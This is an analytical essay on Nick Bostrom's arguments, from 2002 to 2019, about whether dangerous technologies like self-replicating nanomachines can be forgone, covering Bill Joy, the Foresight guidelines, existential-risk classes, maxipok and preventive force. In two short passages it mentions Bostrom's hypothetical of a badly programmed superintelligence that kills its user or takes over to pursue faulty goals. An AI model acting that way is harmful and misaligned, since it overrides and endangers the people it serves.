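# Nick Bostrom on whether dangerous technologies can be forgone, from existential risks (2002) to the vulnerable world hypothesis (2019)

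## What does it mean to forgo a technology, and who raised the question in 2000?

To forgo a technology is to decide against building or using it because of the harm it could do. The idea had precedents in the treaties states signed against chemical and biological weapons, and in the rules American biologists accepted in the 1970s for experiments that splice genes from one organism into another. Around 2000, some technologists and philosophers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, began to ask whether people should forgo machines and organisms that nobody had yet made and whose misuse might kill everyone. Between 2002 and 2019, Bostrom wrote a series of works on what he named existential risks, those whose bad outcome would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He returned several times to whether humanity could simply decline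 to develop the inventions behind such risks.

### Bill Joy's essay

In April 2000, *Wired* magazine ran a cover story titled "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems. Joy feared robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules. That October, Dixon (2000) reported in *Manifest Technology* that Joy thought these fields could make humans an endangered species.

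Joy had tried out part of the argument six months earlier, in a brief talk to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which had just elected him. An agreement he had with *Wired* delayed the Academy's printing of the talk. Much of *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads* is hopeful. Joy expected gene manipulation to cure diseases, atomic-scale manufacturing to make goods very cheap, and computers to be a million times more powerful than the personal computers of the day by 2029. But he worried that the new technologies would be much harder to control than the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons of the twentieth century. Those weapons often required large-scale work, such as uranium processing, or specialized knowledge and facilities that few people had. Joy expected the new technologies to be small, portable and available to small groups.

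Joy argued in the *Wired* essay that self-replication made this worse. A bomb goes off only once, but a robot, an engineered microbe or a nanoscale machine that can copy itself might keep multiplying after a single release, so the size of the harm would no longer depend on the size of the effort behind it. If small groups had access to such technologies, a handful of people could do what had once taken a state. Nobody had built such a nanoscale machine in 2000, and Joy was reasoning about what the three fields might make possible.

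Joy's remedy was relinquishment, which means deciding not to develop a technology or pursue a line of knowledge. He wanted people to hold back the technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", a phrase that the philosopher Max More quoted, with some scorn, in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). This goes further than banning a weapon, because it would also restrict the underlying science, which medicines depend on too.

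Bostrom came to the question as part of the circle that was answering Joy. He is Swedish and has a background in physics and philosophy. Edge's *Nick Bostrom* records that he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. Transhumanists want people to use technology to extend human capacities. According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, he lectured at Yale from 2000 to 2002 and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from its start in 2005 until it closed in April 2024.

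Bostrom's first paper on the subject grew out of a talk he gave in April 2001 at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology and plans for its dangers. In a short notice to Foresight's readers, *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered them the draft and wondered whether it might become one of the institute's white papers. The finished paper, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002), cites Joy's essay in a footnote, where Bostrom remarks that the controversy around the essay had drawn attention to some of the same dangers. The acknowledgements list Joy among the people with whom Bostrom had discussed the paper.

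### Kinds of relinquishment

A proposal to forgo a technology has to specify how long the restraint lasts, what it covers and who takes part. Joy's essay and the replies to it differ on all three.

By forgoing a technology, Joy meant never developing it. Delay is a weaker policy. In 2002 Bostrom wanted to delay biological warfare agents for as long as possible while vaccines, drugs and sensors advanced. He called the general approach differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. People can also develop a technology and then refrain from using it. For example, nine states have nuclear weapons, but no state has used one in war since 1945.

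These policies require very different amounts of restraint. Never developing a technology requires every later generation to hold back and keep watch. Delaying it requires restraint only until a defence exists, so delay is a poor policy when no defence is in sight. If people develop the technology but don't use it, the danger depends on who can get access to it.

Relinquishment is general if it covers all invention and targeted if it covers one field or device. Few people have wanted general relinquishment. The usual example in the arguments of 2000 was Ted Kaczynski, the American bomber known as the Unabomber, who wanted people to renounce technology altogether. Joy's proposal was targeted, but it covered three whole fields. A rule against one type of machine is also targeted and gives up far less, but the surrounding science carries on, so more and more people come to know nearly enough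 to build the forbidden machine.

If one company or country gives up a technology and the others do not, the technology still arrives, perhaps a little later, and in other hands. Extropy Institute's reply compares this to unilateral disarmament. According to More, giving up a technology alone would raise the chance of disaster, because the responsible would have nothing to defend themselves with. If everybody abstains, that objection disappears, but the ban has to be enforced. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, wrote that a ban that is 99.99 per cent effective could still leave the technology with the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. A leak of that size would hardly matter for most products, but a single leak of something that copies itself may be enough to cause a disaster.

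All of this concerns whether people could forgo a technology if they wanted to. Whether they should is a separate question, and More divided his reply between the two, arguing in one part that relinquishment cannot work and in another that it is unethical.

On the first point, he put the chances of worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. Six billion people, many of them badly in need of what the new fields promised, would not agree to it, and the world had already failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, which are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. Jacobstein thought cooperation on atomic weapons had been partially effective over several decades because the raw materials were not widely available. Nanotechnology would not have that constraint, since its mature forms could run on carbon. The two men were therefore equally pessimistic about banning the kind of technology that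 worried Joy. In a way Joy was too, because he wanted relinquishment on the grounds that the new technologies lacked the bottlenecks of the old ones, and that lack also makes relinquishment hard to carry out.

In his ethical argument, More conceded that relinquishment would be the rational and moral choice if it drastically cut the odds of extinction and required little sacrifice. He likened this to Pascal's wager, in which a small sacrifice protects against an enormous loss, but he denied both premises. He argued that worldwide relinquishment would not happen and that partial relinquishment would make things worse. He also thought the sacrifice would be large, since billions of people would go on suffering and dying from conditions that genetic and nanotechnological medicine might treat. This is a respectable argument, but it depends on his claim in the first half of the essay that worldwide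 relinquishment would not happen. Someone who thought a worldwide agreement had a fair chance would have to weigh the medicines against the extinction risk again.

More also made a claim that does not depend on feasibility. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved humanity's odds of survival, it would not be the most ethical choice for those who value the unfettered search for knowledge and progress. This claim is harder to accept, because extinction would end that search too.

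### The narrow alternative

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and forecaster whose predictions had helped to alarm Joy, accepted that self-replicating technologies were dangerous. In *Promise + Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that their development was inevitable and that the right response was ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. He gave his reasons more fully in *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, an exchange with Michael Dertouzos of MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science. Both men thought Joy's proposal was wrong, but they agreed on little else.

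Kurzweil argues there that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it is the result of a long trend towards miniaturization, advanced by many separate projects with different goals. He also argues that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for a person, a company or a nation. If law-abiding people abandoned a broad field, he adds, the work would go underground, leaving all the expertise with the least responsible practitioners, such as terrorists.

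The last of these is the weakest because it assumes that a hidden group can do without the universities, suppliers and published papers of an open field. That may be true for a technology close to completion, but it is doubtful for one that still needs decades of basic research. If Joy's bottleneck exists for nanotechnology, it is during those decades.

Dertouzos objected on other grounds. He argued that people have been incapable of judging where technologies are headed, so nobody should give one up based on reasoned prediction alone. This objection would apply to any relinquishment of a technology that does not exist yet, however narrow, but it is weaker when the danger is more specific. For example, one can see the danger of a machine that replicates itself in the open environment without foreseeing the whole future of nanotechnology. Dertouzos and Kurzweil both supported guidelines, regulation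 and computer-assisted surveillance as partial remedies.

Kurzweil was willing to give up that machine. He thought relinquishment "at the right level" belonged in an ethical response, according to extracts from a later article quoted in Foresight Institute's *Fine grained relinquishment of nanotechnology*. His example was a rule from the institute's guidelines, under which nanotechnologists agree not to develop physical entities that can replicate themselves in a natural environment.

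The guidelines were older than Joy's essay. Jacobstein, who led several of the revisions, traces them to a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999, and recalls that the participants were still debating whether the text was ready to publish widely when the *Wired* article appeared. The organisers invited Joy to a session on the draft in May 2000. Although he wanted to relinquish whole fields, including nanotechnology, he made several suggestions for the guidelines, one of them that developers should have to carry insurance. The first public version came out on 14 June, as Foresight Institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000) announced.

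Designers could follow the narrow rule by leaving out something a device needs to replicate on its own. Under the 2006 version's definition, an autonomous replicator must have the machinery to build devices like itself and carry its own design instructions and the means to interpret them. One proposal, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's "broadcast architecture", removes the instructions, so the device must receive them from outside. Another makes the device depend on a substance that does not occur in nature. Jacobstein adds that manufacturing with nanotechnology does not need autonomous replicators at all. If he is right, following the rule would mean giving up almost nothing of value.

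There is some precedent for voluntary rules of this kind. Privately funded laboratories kept submitting their gene-splicing experiments for review under the American guidelines of the 1970s even though they did not have to, and the authorities later relaxed the rules step by step. Jacobstein contrasts this with the treaty against biological weapons, which states began violating on a massive scale "even before the ink was dry". A government that wants a weapon has much more reason to cheat than those laboratories did.

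The narrow version falls short of Joy's worry because a design rule prevents accidents only among people who follow it. Jacobstein concedes that a sophisticated and determined adversary could get around most guidelines and built-in controls. In 2002, Bostrom thought accidents with nanotechnology were a smaller concern than malicious use, which he put at the top of his list of ways intelligent life might come to a sudden end. Against malicious use, Kurzweil and the Foresight group relied on defences, policing and speed, hoping that responsible developers would stay ahead. Kurzweil called this a race, but neither he nor the guidelines could establish whether the defenders would win it. Bostrom's 2002 paper begins from the possibility that they would not.

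### The works by Bostrom

The argument runs through eight texts. Unless the entry says otherwise, Bostrom is the sole author.

- **2002:** *Existential Risks*, a classification of the dangers with recommendations for policy.
- **2006:** "What is a Singleton?", on a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level.
- **2009:** "The Future of Humanity", a book chapter. It contains the technological completion conjecture, the claim that if research does not effectively stop, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could give.
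- **2011:** "Information Hazards", on the harm that can come from spreading true information.
- **2013:** "Existential Risk Reduction as Global Priority", which reworks the ideas of 2002.
- **2014:** *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence.
- **2016:** "The Unilateralist's Curse", with Anders Sandberg and Tom Douglas, on what goes wrong when any one member of a group can act alone.
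- **2019:** "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", in which Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn.

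## What did the 2002 paper count as an existential risk?

In the 2002 paper, Bostrom sorted risks by scope, meaning the size of the group in danger, and by intensity, meaning how badly each member of the group would fare. Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to live with it. A terminal harm kills them or leaves them never again able to lead the sort of life they aspire to, as permanent enslavement or life in prison would. These categories combine into six kinds of risk, and the journal version gives examples of five.

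| | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| **Personal** | Theft of your car | Death |
| **Local** | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| **Global** | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

Bostrom's 2002 paper classes existential risks as global in scope and terminal in intensity. Under its definition, a permanent and drastic loss of potential is enough even without extinction, so an existential disaster could leave billions of people alive. The definition also refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than human beings. A commentary published by CAPAS, a centre for apocalyptic studies in Heidelberg, calls this wording strange because that life might one day be some form of artificial intelligence.

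An event can cause a great deal of suffering without being an existential risk. Bostrom classed a conventional world war, a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade, and a temporary worldwide dark age as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover. He noted that an endurable risk may still be very serious.

Bostrom measured the probability of a risk by the best estimate people can make at the time. His example is the first atomic test, in 1945, which some people had worried might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still called the test the first man-made existential risk because nobody could be sure then. A best current estimate is also the only kind available for machines that nobody has yet built.

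### Why trial and error fails

People learned to manage car accidents, epidemics and dangerous animals by suffering the harm, limiting the damage and doing better next time. Bostrom thought this could not work for existential risks, because there would be no second chance. People would have to foresee the danger and act before anything had gone wrong, accepting the expense and perhaps moral compromises. He also doubted that institutions and fears formed by survivable disasters would suit the task. And since everyone benefits from a lower risk of extinction whether or not they paid for it, each country has a reason to let others pay.

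Bostrom acknowledged that milder versions of a danger can sometimes help people estimate the risk. For instance, astronomers can use small meteor impacts to estimate how often large ones will occur. But most of the risks that worried him had no such precedent.

The literary scholars Schuster and Woods dispute the idea that humanity gets only one chance. In *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of their book *Calamity Theory* (2021), they object that it depends on an AI or a doomsday weapon working fully from the start. This is a fair point about technologies that arrive in stages, since people can survive early failures and learn from them. The objection is weaker for something that copies itself, because a single release could cause the whole disaster.

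### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, whose names he adapted partly from the closing lines of T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men". He defined three of the classes in terms of what he called posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings who live much longer than people do now and have much greater physical and intellectual capacities.

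A bang is a relatively sudden extinction, caused by accident or on purpose. Besides the malicious use of nanotechnology, Bostrom listed nuclear war, an engineered virus and a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than people. In his example of bad programming, people ask the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

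In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity. After a nuclear war, for example, the survivors might be unable to rebuild an industrial society because earlier generations had used up the coal and oil that were easiest to extract. Or a religious or ecological movement might take over the world and stop technological progress, using surveillance or mind control to make its rule permanent.

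Shrieks are outcomes in which some form of posthumanity arrives but realizes only a very small part of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom imagined a person who, once copied into a computer, improves their own mind so quickly that nobody else can catch up. The world would then reflect one egoist's preferences. A repressive world government could produce a similar result if its founders controlled the first superintelligence and chose its goals.

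In a whimper, a posthuman civilization gradually and irrevocably loses the things people value. Bostrom's main example is evolutionary competition among minds that run on computers. These minds could copy themselves almost instantly, so competition would be fast, and those that spent resources on play or other unproductive pleasures would lose ground. Eventually there might be nobody left who enjoyed anything. He also listed conquest by a more advanced alien civilization, which he thought later generations could worry about.

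The classes describe outcomes, so the same cause can appear in more than one. A badly programmed superintelligence causes a bang if it kills everyone and a shriek if it takes over and pursues its faulty goals. A world government causes a crunch if it stops progress before posthumanity, and may cause a shriek if it takes charge during the transition.

Bostrom's subjective opinion was that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He added that even a risk of about 1 per cent would deserve very serious attention. He set no date by which the disaster would have to happen. He described two ways of estimating the probability. One is to assign a probability to each scenario and subtract the total from one to get the chance of success. The other is to reason from general facts, such as the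 absence of any sign of extraterrestrial civilizations, which might mean that nearly all of them destroy themselves once they reach a certain level of technology. But he gave only a rough order of likelihood for the individual scenarios, without probabilities, so readers cannot check the 25 per cent figure.

The 25 per cent estimate covers all four classes, not just extinction. Bostrom thought a crunch was much less likely than a bang, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability.

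### Why giving up technology counts as a disaster

Suppose that humanity renounced all further invention and kept to the decision for ever. Even if nobody died as a result, this would be an existential disaster under the 2002 definition. The argument is short:

1. A permanent and drastic loss of potential is an existential disaster.
2. The potential in question includes the potential to become posthuman.
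3. Nobody can become posthuman without technologies that do not yet exist.
4. If people give up new technology for good, they therefore lose that potential while human life goes on, which is a crunch.

Bostrom himself concluded that people should not blame technology for existential risks, because failing to develop technological civilization would already be a crunch, of the kind he called "technological arrest". He argued that only technology gave humanity any chance of avoiding existential disaster, although it now also created the greatest risks.

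Bostrom was stretching the term "technological arrest" by applying it to deliberate renunciation. He had introduced it to mean that the step to posthumanity might prove too difficult, and noted in a footnote that our activities could not properly be said to cause it. Renunciation would be a choice, so it fits better under the crunch in which a world government, or some other stable social order, halts progress. Both outcomes count as existential disasters.

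The conclusion applies only to permanent restraint that gives up a great deal. Delaying a technology while a defence is developed is not a crunch, even if people die waiting, because the delay is not permanent. The Foresight Institute's rule against machines that replicate in the open environment gives up too little to count. Bill Joy's proposal is harder to classify. His three fields are the ones most likely to produce longer lives and greater capacities, so giving up all of them for good would probably be a crunch. The CAPAS commentary concludes more broadly that any social or political tendency that held back such progress would be an existential risk, but this is true only of tendencies that could hold it back permanently.

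Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb for moral action, which he called maxipok. It holds that people should maximize the probability of an "okay" outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He contrasted it with maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst case. Since no act can rule out extinction, the worst case is always extinction, and under maximin, everyone should enjoy the present as if there were no tomorrow.

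If people permanently renounce technology, the chance of an okay outcome is zero by definition. Maxipok therefore favours continuing technological development unless it is certain to end in existential disaster. If the risk of disaster is 25 per cent, Bostrom's minimum estimate, continuing gives a 75 per cent chance of an okay outcome. Even if the risk is 99 per cent, continuing gives a 1 per cent chance.

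The result changes for someone who values a long, peaceful and technologically static future. Let *v* be the value of that future as a fraction of the value of an okay one (under maxipok, *v* is in effect zero), and count the disasters that development might bring as worth nothing. If renunciation removed all risk, a generous assumption since asteroids would remain, it would be the better choice whenever *v* is greater than 1 − *p*. The static future would then have to be worth more than three quarters of an okay one if *p* is 25 per cent, but only more than a tenth if *p* is 90 per cent.

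Under Bostrom's definition, permanent general relinquishment would itself be an existential disaster, so it could never meet Max More's condition that the sacrifice be small. But Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb and said that other moral objectives exist, so he was not committed to continuing to develop technology at any risk.

### The 2013 classification

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom redefined an existential risk as one that threatens Earth-originating intelligent life with premature extinction, or threatens "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He replaced the concept of posthumanity with that of technological maturity, the state in which a civilization has nearly all the technological capability that is physically achievable. He also revised the classes of risk, which became human extinction before maturity, permanent stagnation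 short of it, flawed realization (reaching maturity in a form that is bad beyond repair) and subsequent ruination (reaching maturity with good prospects but later losing them).

| 2002 class | Closest 2013 class |
|---|---|
| Bang | Human extinction, or subsequent ruination if it comes after maturity |
| Crunch | Permanent stagnation |
| Shriek | Flawed realization |
| Whimper | Flawed realization if the decline was unavoidable from the start, otherwise subsequent ruination |

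The 2013 revision closed some gaps. If people gradually lost their fertility and died out over several centuries, this would be an existential disaster by the 2002 definition but would fit none of its four classes. It is too slow for a bang, human life does not continue as it does in a crunch, and the other two classes require posthumans. The 2013 classification counts it as human extinction. The 2013 definition also includes the word "premature", which excludes a civilization that ends after achieving most of what it could. Bostrom had already said in 2002 that such an ending would not be a whimper, but his definition made no exception for it.

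He also changed the grid. Ageing kills everybody now alive, so on a literal reading of the 2002 table it is both global and terminal, though humanity survives it. In a book Bostrom co-edited in 2008, the scope of an existential risk is "transgenerational". *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) explains this as affecting everyone alive now and all the generations that could come to exist. By 2013 the terms were "pan-generational" for scope and "crushing" for intensity.

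None of this strengthens the case for relinquishment. Bostrom divided permanent stagnation into collapse without recovery, repeated collapse and plateauing, and a civilization that has stopped inventing for good has plateaued. If anything, relinquishment counted as a failure more clearly than before, because he now measured failure by technological capability.

### The value assumption in "potential"

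The argument against renunciation depends on what one takes humanity's potential to be. Bostrom partly acknowledged this in 2002, when he wrote that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable. The critics ask why he counted a static human future as a failure before settling that question.

Schuster and Woods first argue that the grid sets the bar for an existential risk far too high, since genocide, slavery and the world wars all fall below it. They also object to Bostrom's remark that the worst of these were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In their view, people who commit genocide want to permanently remove some ways of being human from the earth, which fits Bostrom's own phrase about curtailing potential. Bostrom could answer that the grid sorts harms by scope without ranking the victims, and that humanity as a whole did go on.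 That would defend the grid but not the remark about ripples, because he also claimed that these events had not significantly affected the total of human suffering or happiness, or determined the long-term fate of the species, and no definition can establish that.

Their objection to maxipok bears more directly on technology. They write that humanity cannot achieve even a modest-sounding okay outcome by staying as it is: "To just be okay is not okay." They find it astonishing that merely remaining human should be a kind of existential threat. They also do not accept that a technological plateau is a plateau in everything that matters. They recall that Picasso is supposed to have said, on seeing the cave paintings at Lascaux, that we have invented nothing.

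The fullest critique came partly from Bostrom's own institute. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp, writing from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argue that the field's founding definitions depend on three beliefs, which they together call the techno-utopian approach. These are transhumanism; total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximize total well-being, which makes additional happy lives a gain; and strong longtermism, the view that the best choice is often whichever has the best expected effect on the far future. A revised version of the paper appeared as a book chapter in 2024.

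Cremer and Kemp argue in the 2024 version that few people hold these beliefs. In one survey of philosophers, 23.6 per cent were consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and only some of those are total utilitarians. They concede that an unpopular view may still be true, but they worry that a small group is basing advice for everyone on it. They also point out that Bostrom's framework puts extinction by nuclear war in the same category as a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress. This is accurate as a criticism of maxipok, which does not distinguish between the two outcomes, but it goes too far as a criticism of the definition, because outcomes in the same category need not be equally bad.

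The possible size of the future population does not by itself support Bostrom's view that stagnation is nearly as bad as extinction, either. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate of 10^16 future people if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives in expectation, an argument of the kind Bostrom made in 2013 with larger numbers. But a civilization that stayed on Earth with roughly its present technology might also contain most of those people. To support his view, Bostrom needs the far higher estimates that assume space settlement and digital minds, or the claim that posthuman lives are much better than ours.

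Bostrom partly answered this in the 2013 paper. He accepted that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, and argued that they should therefore preserve their ability to recognize value and steer towards it. This can support his treatment of stagnation, because a technologically mature civilization could still choose a simple life, while one that had permanently lost the ability to develop would have no alternative.

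This is a good reply, but it works only if humanity's options survive the pursuit of technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp stress that most of the risk comes from the technologies needed to reach maturity, so people who pursue it to keep their options open also risk losing them all. They would prefer to study extinction, which almost everybody wants to avoid, separately from the question of which futures are good. Separating the two would also prevent a common mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord later put the chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and journalists have repeatedly reported this as the chance of extinction.

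Suppose a well-informed humanity deliberated for a long time and freely decided to stop before becoming posthuman. Under the 2002 wording, this would still be a crunch, because people would have permanently thwarted their chance to do so. The 2013 definition might exclude this case, because the life they chose might be the desirable one. But their society would still count as permanent stagnation, which is one of the 2013 classes of existential risk.

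Recent writers have not agreed on a replacement. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the possible causes of extinction, still defines existential risk in Bostrom's 2013 words. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh deliberately uses a narrower definition, covering only the danger of human extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A society without new technology might thrive, so it is unclear whether giving up technology is a catastrophe under her definition.

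In *Concepts of Existential Catastrophe*, a survey of possible definitions, Greaves says she thinks human extinction is a useful concept but does not cover every case of interest. One choice she sets out is whether a catastrophe is a loss of potential or a loss of expected value, meaning the sum of the values of all possible futures, each weighted by its probability. The choice matters for a worldwide ban that later generations could lift but probably would not. Such a ban would leave humanity's potential intact, since people could still resume development, but it might greatly reduce the expected value of the future, at least for someone who shares Bostrom's hopes for it.

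## Why did Bostrom think in 2002 that bans would fail?

Bostrom's definition of existential risk gave him a reason to oppose a permanent end to invention. It gave him no reason to tolerate particular weapons, and he did want to hold back machines that could eat the biosphere while copying themselves. But he doubted that a ban on such machines would work. He made the argument in one paragraph near the end of the 2002 paper, and it has three premises:

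1. If a technology is feasible and has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing it.
2. In a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance, it is extremely hard to make a ban completely watertight, at least if the technology needs no rare materials or large factories.
3. For some technologies, a single breach of the ban could be terminal.

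Bostrom concluded that some policies are unworkable because enforcement is limited, and that people should concentrate on influencing how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He limited his claim about watertight bans to "today's world", leaving open whether a world with fewer independent powers or more surveillance could enforce bans better.

### Why one breach matters

Bostrom thought imperfectly enforced regulation might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, because the damage depends on how much people release. If a few factories cheat, the ozone layer recovers a little more slowly. But the amount released hardly matters for destructive nanobots that replicate in the natural environment, because the nanobots from one successful release could make more.

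Like Joy, Bostrom thought destructive nanobots would be harder to police than nuclear weapons. He also expected them to be considerably easier to build than an effective defence, which he pictured as a worldwide immune system made of nanotechnology. There would probably be a period of vulnerability before that defence was ready.

Bostrom also doubted that dangerous knowledge could be kept secret. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for pest control had recently produced a modified mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half of the vaccinated ones. They soon published the work openly. Bostrom found it hard to see how anyone could contain information from open research in biotechnology, however dangerous it was, and he thought the same of nanotechnology. The mousepox researchers were not trying to make a weapon, so a ban that covered their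 experiment would have to cover ordinary biology, where the medical and commercial reasons to continue are strongest.

Bostrom thought international agreement might not help, because less scrupulous countries could carry on even if most countries passed and enforced laws against a destructive form of nanotechnology. He also doubted that the others could always pay them to stop. When a treaty needs every country's signature, each country that has not signed can hold out for a larger payment, and the bargaining may collapse even though all of them would be better off with the treaty. Rival states might feel compelled to go ahead. He cited an argument that nanotechnology would give them even stronger reasons than nuclear weapons did to keep building up their arsenals and to strike first in a crisis.

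### The assembler scenario

Bostrom considered a case in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a device that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision, given a design, raw chemicals and energy. It is already clear that dangerous replicators will be much easier to build than a reliable defence against them, and designs for the replicators may be on the internet. All but the last few stages of the research behind the assembler have been published, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too.

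In this situation, he argued, the technology would soon reach hostile states and hate groups, and perhaps eventually lone individuals. Sooner or later somebody would release a replicator and destroy the biosphere. The only option would be to stop assemblers from spreading until a reliable defence was in place. He proposed three steps:

1. Countries agree to limit the uses of assemblers and to accept a thorough monitoring programme.
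2. The countries that have agreed put pressure on those that refuse.
3. If all persuasion fails, they threaten force or use it.

Bostrom wrote that the regulation would be temporary and need not ban assemblers. Elsewhere in the paper, he mentioned the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler's idea of keeping assemblers in sealed, tamperproof laboratories. The proposal therefore aims to control proliferation. The laboratory has already built the assembler when the scenario begins, so it is too late to forgo it. Countries instead give up the freedom to use it as they like for a time.

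There is some tension between this plan and his doubts about bans. If one breach could kill everyone, the controls must be as watertight as a ban, though only until a defence is ready. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of a fatal breach each year. The controls then have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting ten years, but only about a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century. The plan is therefore reasonable if a defence is a decade away, and much less so if it is several generations away. Bostrom did not estimate the wait, but he listed whether nanotechnology could be kept strictly regulated for a long time among the questions that people would need to answer.

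The threat of force does not remove this difficulty, because it works on governments but not on a malicious person in a country that has already signed. Enforcement would therefore depend mostly on monitoring, which is one reason Bostrom wanted to promote surveillance technology. He acknowledged that dictators could abuse it, and favoured the writer David Brin's idea of two-way transparency, in which people can also watch the agencies that watch them.

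### Does commercial potential make development inevitable?

Bostrom gave no evidence for his first premise, that people will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential. The premise is plausible where many companies and countries compete, because any that hold back leave the profits to others, but it supports less of his argument than it seems to.

The premise is about whether people develop a technology, but governments can also restrict one after it is developed. They restricted the chemicals that destroy ozone after companies had sold them for decades, even though the profits were large.

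The premise also applies to the assembler but not to the weapon. An assembler would be enormously valuable to industry, but it is hard to see who would buy a nanobot that eats soil and copies itself, especially if Jacobstein was right that manufacturers can do without autonomous replicators. Commercial pressure might therefore make the weapon possible, but someone would still have to want to make it. How much this matters depends on how much work it takes to turn a commercial assembler into a replicator. In the assembler scenario it takes very little, because the designs may already be online. If it took a large team many years, a ban on replicators might be enforceable while the industry carried on.

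In discussing how progress might end, Bostrom wrote that economic and technological progress "may not be as inevitable as it appears to us". He pointed out that many regions struggle to build institutions that support growth, and that progress in many places has stalled or reversed. This doesn't contradict his premise, because a region can stagnate while others go on inventing. Examples of people deliberately forgoing a profitable technology would be better evidence against the premise, and they matter more for the completion conjecture he put forward in 2009.

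Later writers who share much of Bostrom's outlook also doubt that technological development can be stopped. In *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, Haydn Belfield agrees that overall development is hard or impossible to stop, but allows that people may reasonably question this, especially if it means that every possible invention will be made. Avital Balwit, who worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, writes in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that a wholesale pause seems deeply implausible short of a disaster. Both are discussing technology as a whole. Stopping work on one device is much easier, so a particular ban could succeed even if they are right.

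Belfield also disagrees with Bostrom about who the likely offenders are. He argues, against Bostrom's later discussion of mass surveillance, that existential risks have come largely from armed forces and large companies and will continue to. If he is right, inspectors would need to watch a limited number of organizations instead of billions of people, and a ban could come closer to being watertight. But states with powerful armies are also the hardest offenders to stop.

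### Force against a state that refuses

Bostrom wrote that respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. In the assembler scenario, he thought that a country developing the technology without sufficient regulation would put the rest of the world at greater risk than if it fired several nuclear missiles in random directions. He argued that other countries should therefore treat the decision itself as an act of aggression, and that in such an extreme case they would have a responsibility to use force.

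Bostrom thought any force should be no greater than necessary to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, and that it might be right to compensate the country's people, many of whom would bear little or no blame. He also wanted the public to consider the moral question in advance, because democracies find it difficult to act decisively without some public support. They could not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration might kill everyone.

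Bostrom called this preemptive action. Writers on the ethics of war usually reserve that term for an attack on an enemy who is about to strike. They call an attack on a more distant threat preventive war, which is harder to justify. Bostrom's case is closer to preventive war, because the country that refuses may not want to harm anyone. The danger is that its assemblers will reach somebody who does.

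The argument is strong if everything in the scenario is true, because few people would defend a rule of sovereignty that led to the death of everyone, including the citizens of the country it protected. But Bostrom assumed that the danger was predictable. Real leaders would have a disputed estimate of what a foreign programme could do, perhaps based on secret intelligence. In 2003, the year after the paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that inspectors later could not find.

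Bostrom's account of risk makes such errors easy to excuse. A foreign nanotechnology programme, like the first atomic test, could count as an existential risk and still turn out to be harmless. He set a higher standard for using force, requiring that failing to act would "with high probability" lead to existential catastrophe. This standard reduces the problem, but someone would still have to estimate that probability.

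His maxipok rule would not supply the missing caution either. Let *p* be the probability of existential disaster if a coalition does not attack, and *q* the probability if it does. Maxipok favours attacking whenever *q* is less than *p*. If *p* is 2 per cent and *q* is 1 per cent, it favours a war that kills millions of people, because humanity would survive those deaths. The requirements of high probability, persuasion first and minimum force therefore have to come from other moral principles. Bostrom could accept this, since he considered maxipok only a rule of thumb.

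It would also be easy to underestimate *q*. An attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a nuclear war. Countries that expected to be attacked next might hide their programmes, hurry to finish them or strike first, creating the same instability that Bostrom feared nanotechnology would cause. He did not discuss these effects in the passage on force, though he noted in a footnote that publicly advocating a position could complicate the strategy.

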